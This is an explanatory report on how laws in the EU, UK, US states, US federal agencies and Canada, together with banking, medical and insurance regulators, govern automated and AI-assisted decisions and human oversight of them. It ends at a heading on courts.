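In the first column, one list leads to two kinds of decision. The recruiter considered five people and may have rejected some of them for personal reasons unrelated to the tool. The other 395 lost their chance because of their rank. Choosing to stop at five involved no judgement about any particular applicant below fifth place, though an employer could argue that it was still a human decision.

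In the EU, the employer would then need one of the three justifications for an automated decision. The 2018 guidelines accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when a company receives tens of thousands of applications. The argument is much weaker for 400 applications, because a recruiter could read them all in less than a week. The Commission's proposal would help the employer. In the UK, the employer could usually go ahead, but would have to let the applicant contest the result.

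If an outside company supplied the ranking, the applicant might also have a claim against that company under the SCHUFA ruling. That case concerned credit, so applying it to recruitment is an inference. The argument is weaker when the employer built the tool, because the applicant can get an explanation from the organisation that made the decision.

An applicant in California could find out how the tool processed the application and what output it gave. But the employer would not have to offer an appeal if the tool assessed only the ability to do the job and did so without unlawful discrimination. The Colorado applicant would learn less about how the tool worked but could ask for a person to reconsider the rejection.

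Colorado's result is the most predictable of the four. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a nearly identical case, in which a manager mainly interviews the highest-ranked candidates, and concludes that the ranking may have materially influenced the outcome. Under the adopted rules, using a tool to filter or narrow what the decision-maker considers can also count as material influence, so the employer could not avoid the law by hiding the ranks and showing the recruiter only five names.

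### What a narrow trigger rewards

If human involvement exempts a decision from the law, an employer has a reason to add only as much as the exemption requires. A recruiter could glance at each of the other 395 applications for 20 seconds and finish in a little over two hours. The employer could then claim that a person had considered every applicant, and avoid giving notices, explanations and appeals.

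A twenty-second review would probably fail the tests in California, the UK and the EU, since nobody can weigh a CV against a ranking that quickly. But the applicant does not know how long the recruiter spent. Under California's rules, an employer that considers itself exempt need not send a notice, so the applicant may not even know a tool was used. Researchers in New York faced the same obstacle.

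An employer can also qualify for the exemption when human involvement makes its decisions worse. In the experiments described earlier, people who were less accurate than a model often turned its right answers into wrong ones. An employer whose recruiters do this can still satisfy California's test, which requires only that they understand the output, analyse it with other information and have the authority to change the result.

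Colorado's law gives employers less reason to add a token reviewer, because the duties apply with or without one. It also puts the burden of proof on the employer, which has the records and can keep notes of what a recruiter read and when. An applicant would find it almost impossible to show that the recruiter had relied on a score.

Such records can still mislead. A recruiter can leave an application open while doing something else, and a sincere recruiter may not realise that a high rank made an ordinary CV look impressive. A better test would be to show recruiters the ranking for some vacancies, chosen at random, and hide it for the others, much as the Dane County trial did with judges and risk scores. The employer would then compare how often recruiters chose highly ranked candidates in each group. If showing the ranking made little difference, the employer would have good evidence against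 material influence in general, though the ranking might still have decided some individual cases.

### What a broad trigger costs

Business groups argue that Colorado's threshold covers too many decisions. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) that the threshold is much lower than California's. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026) that a low threshold would cover decisions that a person had reached independently.

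The Chamber repeated its objection to the October draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the department to narrow the presumption to match the statute. The request has some merit, because the statute requires the output to affect the outcome, and a recruiter can look at a score without being affected by it. But the statute expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions, and an employer can rebut this one. The real disagreement is over whether the employer should lose when the evidence is unclear, as happens under the presumption, or the applicant, who would usually lose without it.

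The burden falls most heavily on small organisations. Colorado has no revenue threshold, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that even nonprofits must comply. A shop owner who receives 12 applications and asks a chatbot to rank them would probably be covered, because the law excludes general-purpose chatbots only if, among other conditions, nobody intends to use them for consequential decisions. The owner would have to post a notice, write to the 11 unsuccessful applicants, keep records for three years and be ready to review the decision. In California, the same shop would almost certainly be too small for the rules to apply.

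Colorado's law addresses part of the complaint about minor uses by excluding spell-checkers, calculators, routine scheduling and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. The exclusion for summaries may become hard to apply to language models. A model that condenses a CV to one paragraph gives no score, but if the paragraph includes the phrase "limited leadership experience", the recruiter may stop reading there. The exclusion does not cover systems that produce an inference that materially influences the decision, so the employer would have to judge whether that phrase is a summary or an evaluation.

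Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published, and for an estimate of what compliance would cost. The department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations." The Chamber fairly objects that such a promise does not bind the attorney general later. A cost estimate would help both sides, since no one knows how large the burden on small employers will be or how many applicants will ask for a review.

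In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the department's decision to write rules that protect consumers. In October EPIC and its partners called for stronger rules. The experiments on reliance support a broad trigger, because they show that advice can change people's answers even when they are free to reject it. A law that exempts any decision in which a person takes part would miss much of that influence.

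Any benefit to applicants will depend on enforcement. They cannot sue under Colorado's new law, so they rely on the attorney general, who can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, if a fix is possible and the company did not act knowingly or repeatedly. For the first financial year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would take two fifths of one employee's time.

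## What do laws require of human oversight, and can it work?

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that predicts how likely each claimant is to be ineligible. A caseworker sees the prediction and decides whether to pay. Lawmakers usually require someone to oversee the software to guard against wrong predictions. The EU AI Act gives duties to both the developer and the agency, and the US and Canadian governments have rules for their own departments. Researchers disagree about whether people can provide the oversight these rules require.

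### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission expected these to make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Some are stand-alone systems for purposes the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, scoring credit or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Others are part of products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

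The developer has to prepare the system for oversight before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the developer to supply clear instructions and make the system transparent enough for the agency to use its output properly. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. If the developer tested the benefits software on few self-employed people, the agency should be able to learn this from the instructions.

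Developers do not always have the information they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with a bank on a hiring system built around another company's language model. The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for complying with the Act, but it may be unable to find out how the underlying model works. Employers then get incomplete instructions, and their recruiters have less information to use when checking the output.

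The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the main rules on human oversight. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The design must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the benefits software may need less oversight than a system that controls a machine.

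The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border control and asylum, where a false match can have some of the worst consequences. The second check is also less useful if the second person knows that the first has confirmed the match, because the two are then more likely to make the same mistake.

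Article 26 requires the deployer, here the agency, to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that gives trained caseworkers one minute per claim could be accused of failing to support them, but the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers that use a hiring tool are exempt. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the assessment must describe who will be affected, the risks, the oversight measures and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

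Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly harms them. The agency must explain the decision's main elements and the software's role in it. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, this right applies even if a caseworker genuinely considered the claim.

### When the duties apply

The EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems embedded in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards and setting up the national bodies that will supervise and assess the systems.

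Stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 might therefore use it for years without these protections, and developers have a reason to launch before the deadline. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems are unchanged, so the benefits agency could have almost three extra years.

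The amended AI Act also lets the Commission limit specific duties where other EU product law gives at least the same protection (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this will affect. Until then, a company that makes diagnostic software cannot be sure which oversight rules it will have to follow.

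### Accuracy without calibration

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not mention calibration. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without prescribing a metric, and some accuracy figures are nearly useless to a caseworker. If 50 of 1,000 claimants are ineligible, software that rates everyone as eligible is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the 50. A developer could instead report the AUC, but that does not measure calibration either.

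The Act still arguably requires calibration, because overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A caseworker who sees a 30% risk of ineligibility cannot do so if only 10% of claimants with that score turn out to be ineligible. A regulator could therefore ask for a comparison of predicted and observed rates. No court has ruled on this argument, since the duties do not yet apply.

Europe's standards bodies are drafting standards on accuracy and human oversight that developers will be able to follow to show compliance. These standards could require calibration, but it is unclear whether they will. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives the Commission a role in working out how to measure accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Calibration would fit that description. When people compare predictions with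 a decision threshold, calibration matters at least as much as the share of correct answers.

### Rules for the US and Canadian governments

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, even if a person oversees the decision.

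Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees the federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and last revised it substantially in June 2025. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (minor, brief effects) to Level IV (severe, irreversible effects).

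| | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses covered** | The output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The system makes an administrative decision or helps an official make it |
| **Before use** | Testing and an impact assessment | A questionnaire that sets the impact level, with expert review from Level II |
| **Role of people** | Trained operators and oversight suited to the use | No direct involvement needed at Levels I and II; a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
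| **Affected people** | Human review and appeal where appropriate | Notice, explanation and a way to challenge the decision |

Canada's directive covers more uses. A US benefits agency might argue that a score is not a principal basis for refusing a claim because the caseworker also reads the file. Canada's directive would still apply, because the score helps the caseworker decide.

The US memorandum has a clearer sanction. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency that wants to use a system therefore also decides whether to grant it an exception, though it must report waivers to the budget office.

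Canadian departments also have some control over how strictly the rules apply to them. The questionnaire produces an impact score, and scores above 50% put a system at Level III or higher. A department that has taken enough measures to reduce the risks gets a 15% deduction, so a system that initially scored 52% would fall to Level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision. The deduction rewards departments for making systems safer, but it depends on which measures they report, not on how many errors remain.

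Requiring a human decision at the highest levels assumes that a person will improve the outcome, but in the experiments described earlier, people often made a more accurate model's decisions worse. The US memorandum lets agencies choose the form of oversight, so an agency could in principle choose one it has tested. However, the memorandum mainly requires testing of the AI, and an agency can pass without measuring whether its staff catch the AI's mistakes.

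### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on abilities that people mostly lack. In experiments, people struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides can introduce new errors and biases.

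More seriously, Green argues that these policies legitimise flawed tools. Suppose the benefits agency learns that its software wrongly flags many disabled claimants. Without an oversight rule, it would have to fix the software or stop using it, but the rule lets it argue that caseworkers make the final decision and will correct the mistakes. If they cannot, the policy has made it easier for the agency to use a harmful tool and to blame caseworkers for the harm.

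Green instead proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public, or a body that answers to it, would then review the justification and evidence and decide whether to approve the tool. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising approach for the EU.

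The benefits agency might gather the evidence by running the software on past claims and having caseworkers review a sample that includes known errors. If they caught few of the errors, the agency could not list their review as a safeguard. It would have to show that the software was safe enough without their review, redesign the review or abandon the purchase.

Demanding evidence first can also harm people. If caseworkers already refuse many valid claims, delaying better software by two years would leave more people wrongly refused. Some evidence can only be collected by using the tool on real cases, so Green's approach would need to allow limited trials. Public approval also doesn't guarantee quality, because voters and their representatives may favour a tool that saves money but harms an unpopular group.

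People may also want an overseer for reasons that have little to do with average accuracy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three purposes of oversight: correcting errors and bias, keeping someone accountable, and bringing empathy to decisions. They give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has been caring for siblings. A model trained on exam results could not detect this.

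The example is a good reason to keep a person involved when that person can gather new facts. It gives much less support for having someone review a finished score on a screen, because a caseworker who never speaks to claimants is unlikely to learn about their circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly serves these three purposes, and criticise its lack of rules on how deployers should organise oversight.

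### Why awareness is hard to enforce

The EU's lawmakers knew that overseers may defer to AI. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that cited experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, although overseers can also be too reluctant to accept an algorithm's advice.

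The developer, who controls the screen and the instructions, has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. But much of the cause lies with the agency deploying the system, which controls the caseworkers' training, their workload and whether managers penalise them for being slow. Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could still read such a duty for deployers into the requirement that overseers be competent and well supported, but an agency could contest that interpretation.

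A developer may try to comply with Article 14 by adding a warning that people tend to over-rely on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this insufficient because the article requires oversight to be effective, so someone has to check whether the warning worked. This is difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and being aware of a bias does not always prevent it. If a caseworker accepts one wrong prediction, the cause could be automation bias, a misleading document or a mistake the caseworker would have made anyway.

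A regulator would usually need many decisions to find a pattern. It could recreate the working conditions in an experiment, but this would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect cases to depend on psychologists who examine the records and working conditions. If the logs show that a caseworker approved 200 predictions in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, an expert could reasonably conclude that the caseworker was not reviewing the claims. Logs are much weaker evidence against someone who spends five minutes on each claim and still agrees with the software every time.

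Sometimes there is no agreed right answer against which to measure automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose developer promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer may decide that this is fair, because selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law does not rely on a fixed ratio, so accepting the shortlist does not prove automation bias.

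Strict enforcement could also lead developers worried about fines to show too many warnings that their predictions may be wrong. Caseworkers might then reject more correct predictions, which would harm the agency and the claimants. Developers would have little reason to prevent these errors, because Article 14 mentions only over-reliance.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the EU's technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI, including biases other than automation bias. The best check would be to test each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose that cost on every high-risk system. A checklist approved by psychologists would be cheaper but easier to complete without changing anything, and a simple warning is inadequate for the same reason.

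A developer can exempt a system on the Act's list from Article 14 by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already finished. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system can still sway the person who sees it. The developer must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment, as the European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, so Article 14 should still cover most scores that predict a person's behaviour.

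### Oversight in layers

Much of this criticism concerns one person checking one output. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. Real-time oversight lets people correct an output before it causes harm. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight involves checking that the organisation follows the law and its contracts.

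A second layer of oversight might catch patterns that individual caseworkers miss. Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags people who changed their surname, because it fails to match their records, and this happens 20 times a month in an office with 40 caseworkers. Each caseworker sees such a claim about once every two months and may not notice a pattern. An analyst who looks at all successful appeals would see 20 similar cases in a month and could have the record matching repaired. The repair would prevent later errors even if the caseworkers had missed every earlier one.

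Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three levels of success, from least to most demanding: people safely take control when the system fails, people detect and correct wrong outputs, and people and AI together do better than either alone. The discouraging results from experiments on reliance mainly concern the third level, so they do not prove that overseers are useless in an emergency or at spotting an obvious malfunction.

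Detecting errors is not enough to justify human oversight if overseers introduce more errors than they catch and the agency could safely have used the software alone. Systemic oversight also depends on learning about mistakes, but claimants who give up after a wrongful refusal never appear in the appeal statistics, so an analyst may conclude that the software treated them correctly.

More layers can also leave everyone assuming that someone else is responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with only two overseers when they applied their framework to a hypothetical hiring system. They also acknowledge that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. They found the framework helpful for identifying gaps in four hypothetical uses, including hiring and air traffic control, but did not test whether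 it reduced harm.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Green and Gaube et al. both want evidence that oversight works, and both consider more than the individual overseer. They differ mainly over what should happen while that evidence is missing. Green would bar the agency from adopting the tool. Gaube et al. offer a way to organise oversight and improve it while the tool is in use, which is closer to how the AI Act works.

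A trial could test both positions on the benefits software. Researchers would randomly assign offices to three groups. Caseworkers in the first group would decide claims without the software, and those in the other two would review its predictions. The third group would also have a team that analyses the results each month and has the power to change the system. Specialists who had not seen the predictions would recheck a random sample of claims from every office, including claims that nobody appealed. The researchers would also record what the software would have decided alone.

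If ordinary review left about as many wrongful decisions as the software would have made alone, Green would be right that the caseworkers were a poor safeguard. If wrongful decisions in the offices with the extra team fell over time, and ended up below the level in offices without the software, that would support layered oversight. To detect a fall in wrongful decisions from 5% to 4% by the usual statistical standards, specialists would need to recheck about 6,700 claims in each group, and more if claims from the same office tend to be alike.

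To test Green's claim that oversight policies legitimise bad tools, researchers would need to know how often the policies stop agencies from using such tools, which no such trial would measure. They could examine US waivers and discontinued systems since the April 2026 deadline, and follow the assessments that Canadian departments publish to see which tools changed or disappeared afterwards. If the policies very rarely stop a tool, that would fit Green's account, but it could also mean that agencies drop their worst ideas before starting the required paperwork. Records of rejected proposals would help distinguish these explanations, but neither government requires agencies to publish them.

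## How do banks, hospitals and courts govern predictions?

Banks, hospitals and courts relied on predictions long before lawmakers wrote general AI laws, and each field developed its own rules. Bank regulators focus on whether a model works and who has checked it. In medicine, a regulator reviews some products and doctors judge the output of the rest. Courts mostly accept a model's score but limit how much weight a judge may give it.

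### Banks check the model

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the banking rules to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how likely losses were to occur together, and too few independent people had challenged those models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7.

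The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Even an accurate model can therefore be risky, for example if a bank uses a score built for credit cards to approve mortgages. Regulators expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, including those under development or recently retired. They also expected banks to have people with no stake in the result validate each model, including any bought from a vendor, and to review each model at least once a year.

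A bank's validators examine a model's design, watch for changes in the bank's customers or markets, and compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans with an average predicted default risk of 4%, and 520 borrowers default instead of the expected 400, an excess of 30%. If the bank decided beforehand to tolerate an excess of up to 15%, it has to adjust or rebuild the model. Without a limit set in advance, the model's owner could more easily explain the excess away. But the bank sees outcomes only for the loans it made, so a model could pass this test every year even if its predictions lead the bank to reject reliable applicants.

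The central idea of the Federal Reserve and OCC's SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, and an excellent statistician achieves little if the head of lending can ignore the findings. The EU AI Act calls for similar qualities in people who oversee high-risk systems, but a caseworker may have only a few minutes to review a case, much less time than a validator who can spend weeks on thousands of past cases.

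SR 11-7 also explicitly covered the analysis of overrides, according to MathWorks' *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026). If loan officers often overrule a model and turn out to be right, the model is probably missing something. If they are usually wrong, the bank has a reason to restrict their overrides. Few of the rules for hospitals or courts require anyone to check whether overrides turn out to be right.

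### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) loosens parts of the earlier guidance but keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. Banks are still expected to validate vendors' models, even when the vendor withholds the code.

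| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks covered** | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| **Review of each model** | At least once a year | Depends on the model's risk and use |
| **Analysis of overrides** | Expected | Not mentioned |
| **Model risk** | Adverse consequences, including poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
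| **Generative and agentic AI** | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

Regulators also said they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. MathWorks, which sells modelling software, argues that banks should therefore not stop doing work just because SR 26-2 omits it. That is sensible advice for a large bank, but examiners will find it harder to intervene before something goes wrong because they can no longer cite a missed annual review.

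The narrower, purely financial definition of model risk matters to applicants. When a bank refuses a reliable borrower because of a model's error, the borrower may lose the chance to buy a home, but the bank loses only the profit on one loan and could reasonably rank the error as minor under that definition. Banks with less than $30 billion in assets also make many lending decisions, and a bad model affects their applicants just as much.

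The regulators excluded generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, from SR 26-2 because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank replaces its old credit score with a language model that reads each application and estimates the chance of default. The estimate serves the same purpose as the old score, but SR 26-2 doesn't cover the new model, so the bank must work out suitable controls itself. This is at least possible, since Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative models by default before the exclusion, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*

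Examiners still asked banks about AI despite the exclusion. Channel NewsAsia's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that they were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other high-risk areas. By October, they were also asking whether people remained involved in key decisions and how banks could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that the regulators planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. It also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

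The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Under an executive order, US federal agencies now use that term for AI. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework includes an example that sorts uses into four tiers by factors such as the consequences of an error and whether the bank can reverse it. The example puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

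National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains why the OCC thinks ordinary validation may not be enough. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and its supplier may change it at any time. Suppose a bank refuses loans above a 10% risk of default. If its model rates an application at 8% in the morning and 14% in the afternoon, the bank would refuse the loan only in the afternoon. Validators would have to run each test case repeatedly, and start again after every update.

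The OCC also wants anyone who reviews AI output to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject it. But the framework creates no new duties and guides only the OCC's own examiners, so banks that other agencies supervise may face different questions about the same model.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A bank that has properly validated its model can still refuse someone credit because of a mistake in their file. To address this, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and if it refuses, it cannot give a low score as the only reason.

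The reasons a lender gives for denying credit must match the factors that the model actually scored. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of Regulation B, allows several ways of choosing them. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed.

| Factor | Average for people who just passed | Applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 60 | 35 | −25 |
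| Missed payments | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| Length of residence | 32 | 12 | −20 |
| **Total** | **172** | **125** | **−47** |

The lender would give existing debt and length of residence as the reasons. An applicant who has lived at the same address for 12 years would know to look for an error. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how many more years would have been enough. The European court's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case may entitle applicants in the EU to a fuller answer.

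These reasons are harder to produce for a complex model, in which the effect of debt may depend on 50 other factors. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that a lender cannot use a model so opaque that the lender cannot give accurate reasons. Lenders can use a second program to approximate which factors mattered, but they must be able to check its accuracy. A language model makes this harder because it can write a convincing reason that did not affect its estimate.

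The CFPB withdrew that document in May 2025, along with 66 others. Its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the documents' content. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which remain in force. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change the notice requirements.

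The April amendments did remove a related protection. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has no longer recognised claims that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without a good enough business reason. An applicant must now show that the lender meant to discriminate. A lawsuit seeks to overturn the change, and mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act. Giving individuals reasons cannot replace a check for disparities across all applicants. An applicant whose notice correctly lists "length of residence" can't tell from it that the factor excludes far more people from one ethnic group.

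States can also enforce their own laws. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for denying them loans. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* reports that the lender also allegedly let staff override the model without written policies, so that similar applicants got different results.

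### Hospitals rely on product review and the doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must use ordinary medical information rather than analyse medical images or signals, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

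A cardiovascular risk calculator with a published formula fits this idea well. The doctor can see the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, look up how each one affects the risk, and notice if a number is wrong. Software that marks a suspected tumour on a scan falls outside the exemption because it analyses an image. The FDA also considers that a doctor who must act urgently may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Its 2022 guidance listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. By then, Epic's first sepsis model was in wide use without FDA authorisation.

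The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave the doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive for developers to add poor options to a list, but a doctor who sees a single answer may be less likely to think of another.

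The exemption assumes that doctors will review a recommendation if they can, but the experiments on explanations suggest that many won't when checking is hard work. The FDA could test this assumption directly by asking developers to show that typical doctors reject wrong recommendations under realistic conditions.

Device review has limits too. The FDA allows many devices onto the market because they are similar enough to an existing one, often without a trial of whether patients do better. It also cannot know how a model will perform at each hospital. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in which 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Bank examiners would have objected if a large bank had skipped such tests. The Joint Commission, which accredits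 most US hospitals, recommended local testing and monitoring in September 2025, but its guidance is voluntary.

### Information about models in health records

Hospitals get many of their predictive models from the company that supplies their record software. Since January 2025, a federal rule, HTI-1, has required developers of certified record software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its training data, any outside tests, measures of accuracy and fairness, and plans for updates.

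The rule sets no minimum standard of performance, so a developer can comply by disclosing poor results. It mainly helps the few people at a hospital who choose and test models, since a doctor on a ward will rarely read 31 items about a score. For example, buyers of Epic's first sepsis model could have learned from these disclosures that the company had used billing codes to identify cases.

In December 2025 the US health department proposed to remove these requirements as part of a wider plan to cut the rules for record software. It argued that they burdened developers and brought little benefit. Low use by doctors is weak evidence of little benefit, because one well-informed purchasing decision can affect every patient in a hospital. Hospitals that want the information can require it in their contracts, though a small rural hospital has little bargaining power over a national supplier.

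### Limits on insurers

Insurers use predictions to decide whether to pay for care. Suppose a model predicts that a patient recovering from a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home. Such predictions may be accurate on average, but this patient may have had an infection on day 12 and still be unable to walk.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide government-funded health cover, mainly to older Americans. Since January 2024, federal rules have required them to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. A physician or other suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The federal agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help make these decisions, but cannot end payment for nursing care only because a model predicted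 that the patient would be ready to leave. The agency later proposed further rules about AI and in April 2025 decided not to adopt them, but the general rules still cover refusals based on predictions.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the relevant area may do so. AI tools must also use the patient's own medical history and may not base their output solely on data about a group. The law still lets insurers automate approvals. State insurance laws generally cannot regulate employers that pay their workers' health costs directly, so many Californians are not covered.

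A doctor who signs 60 refusals an hour could technically comply with either set of rules. Appeals provide another check, but few people use them. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals of advance approval in 2023. The plans at least partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The share of wrong refusals overall is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but an insurer cannot know how many unappealed refusals were wrong unless it rechecks them. Many of the refusals KFF counted involved no prediction, but patients have sued insurers over refusals they attribute to predictive models.

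### Courts limit the weight of a score

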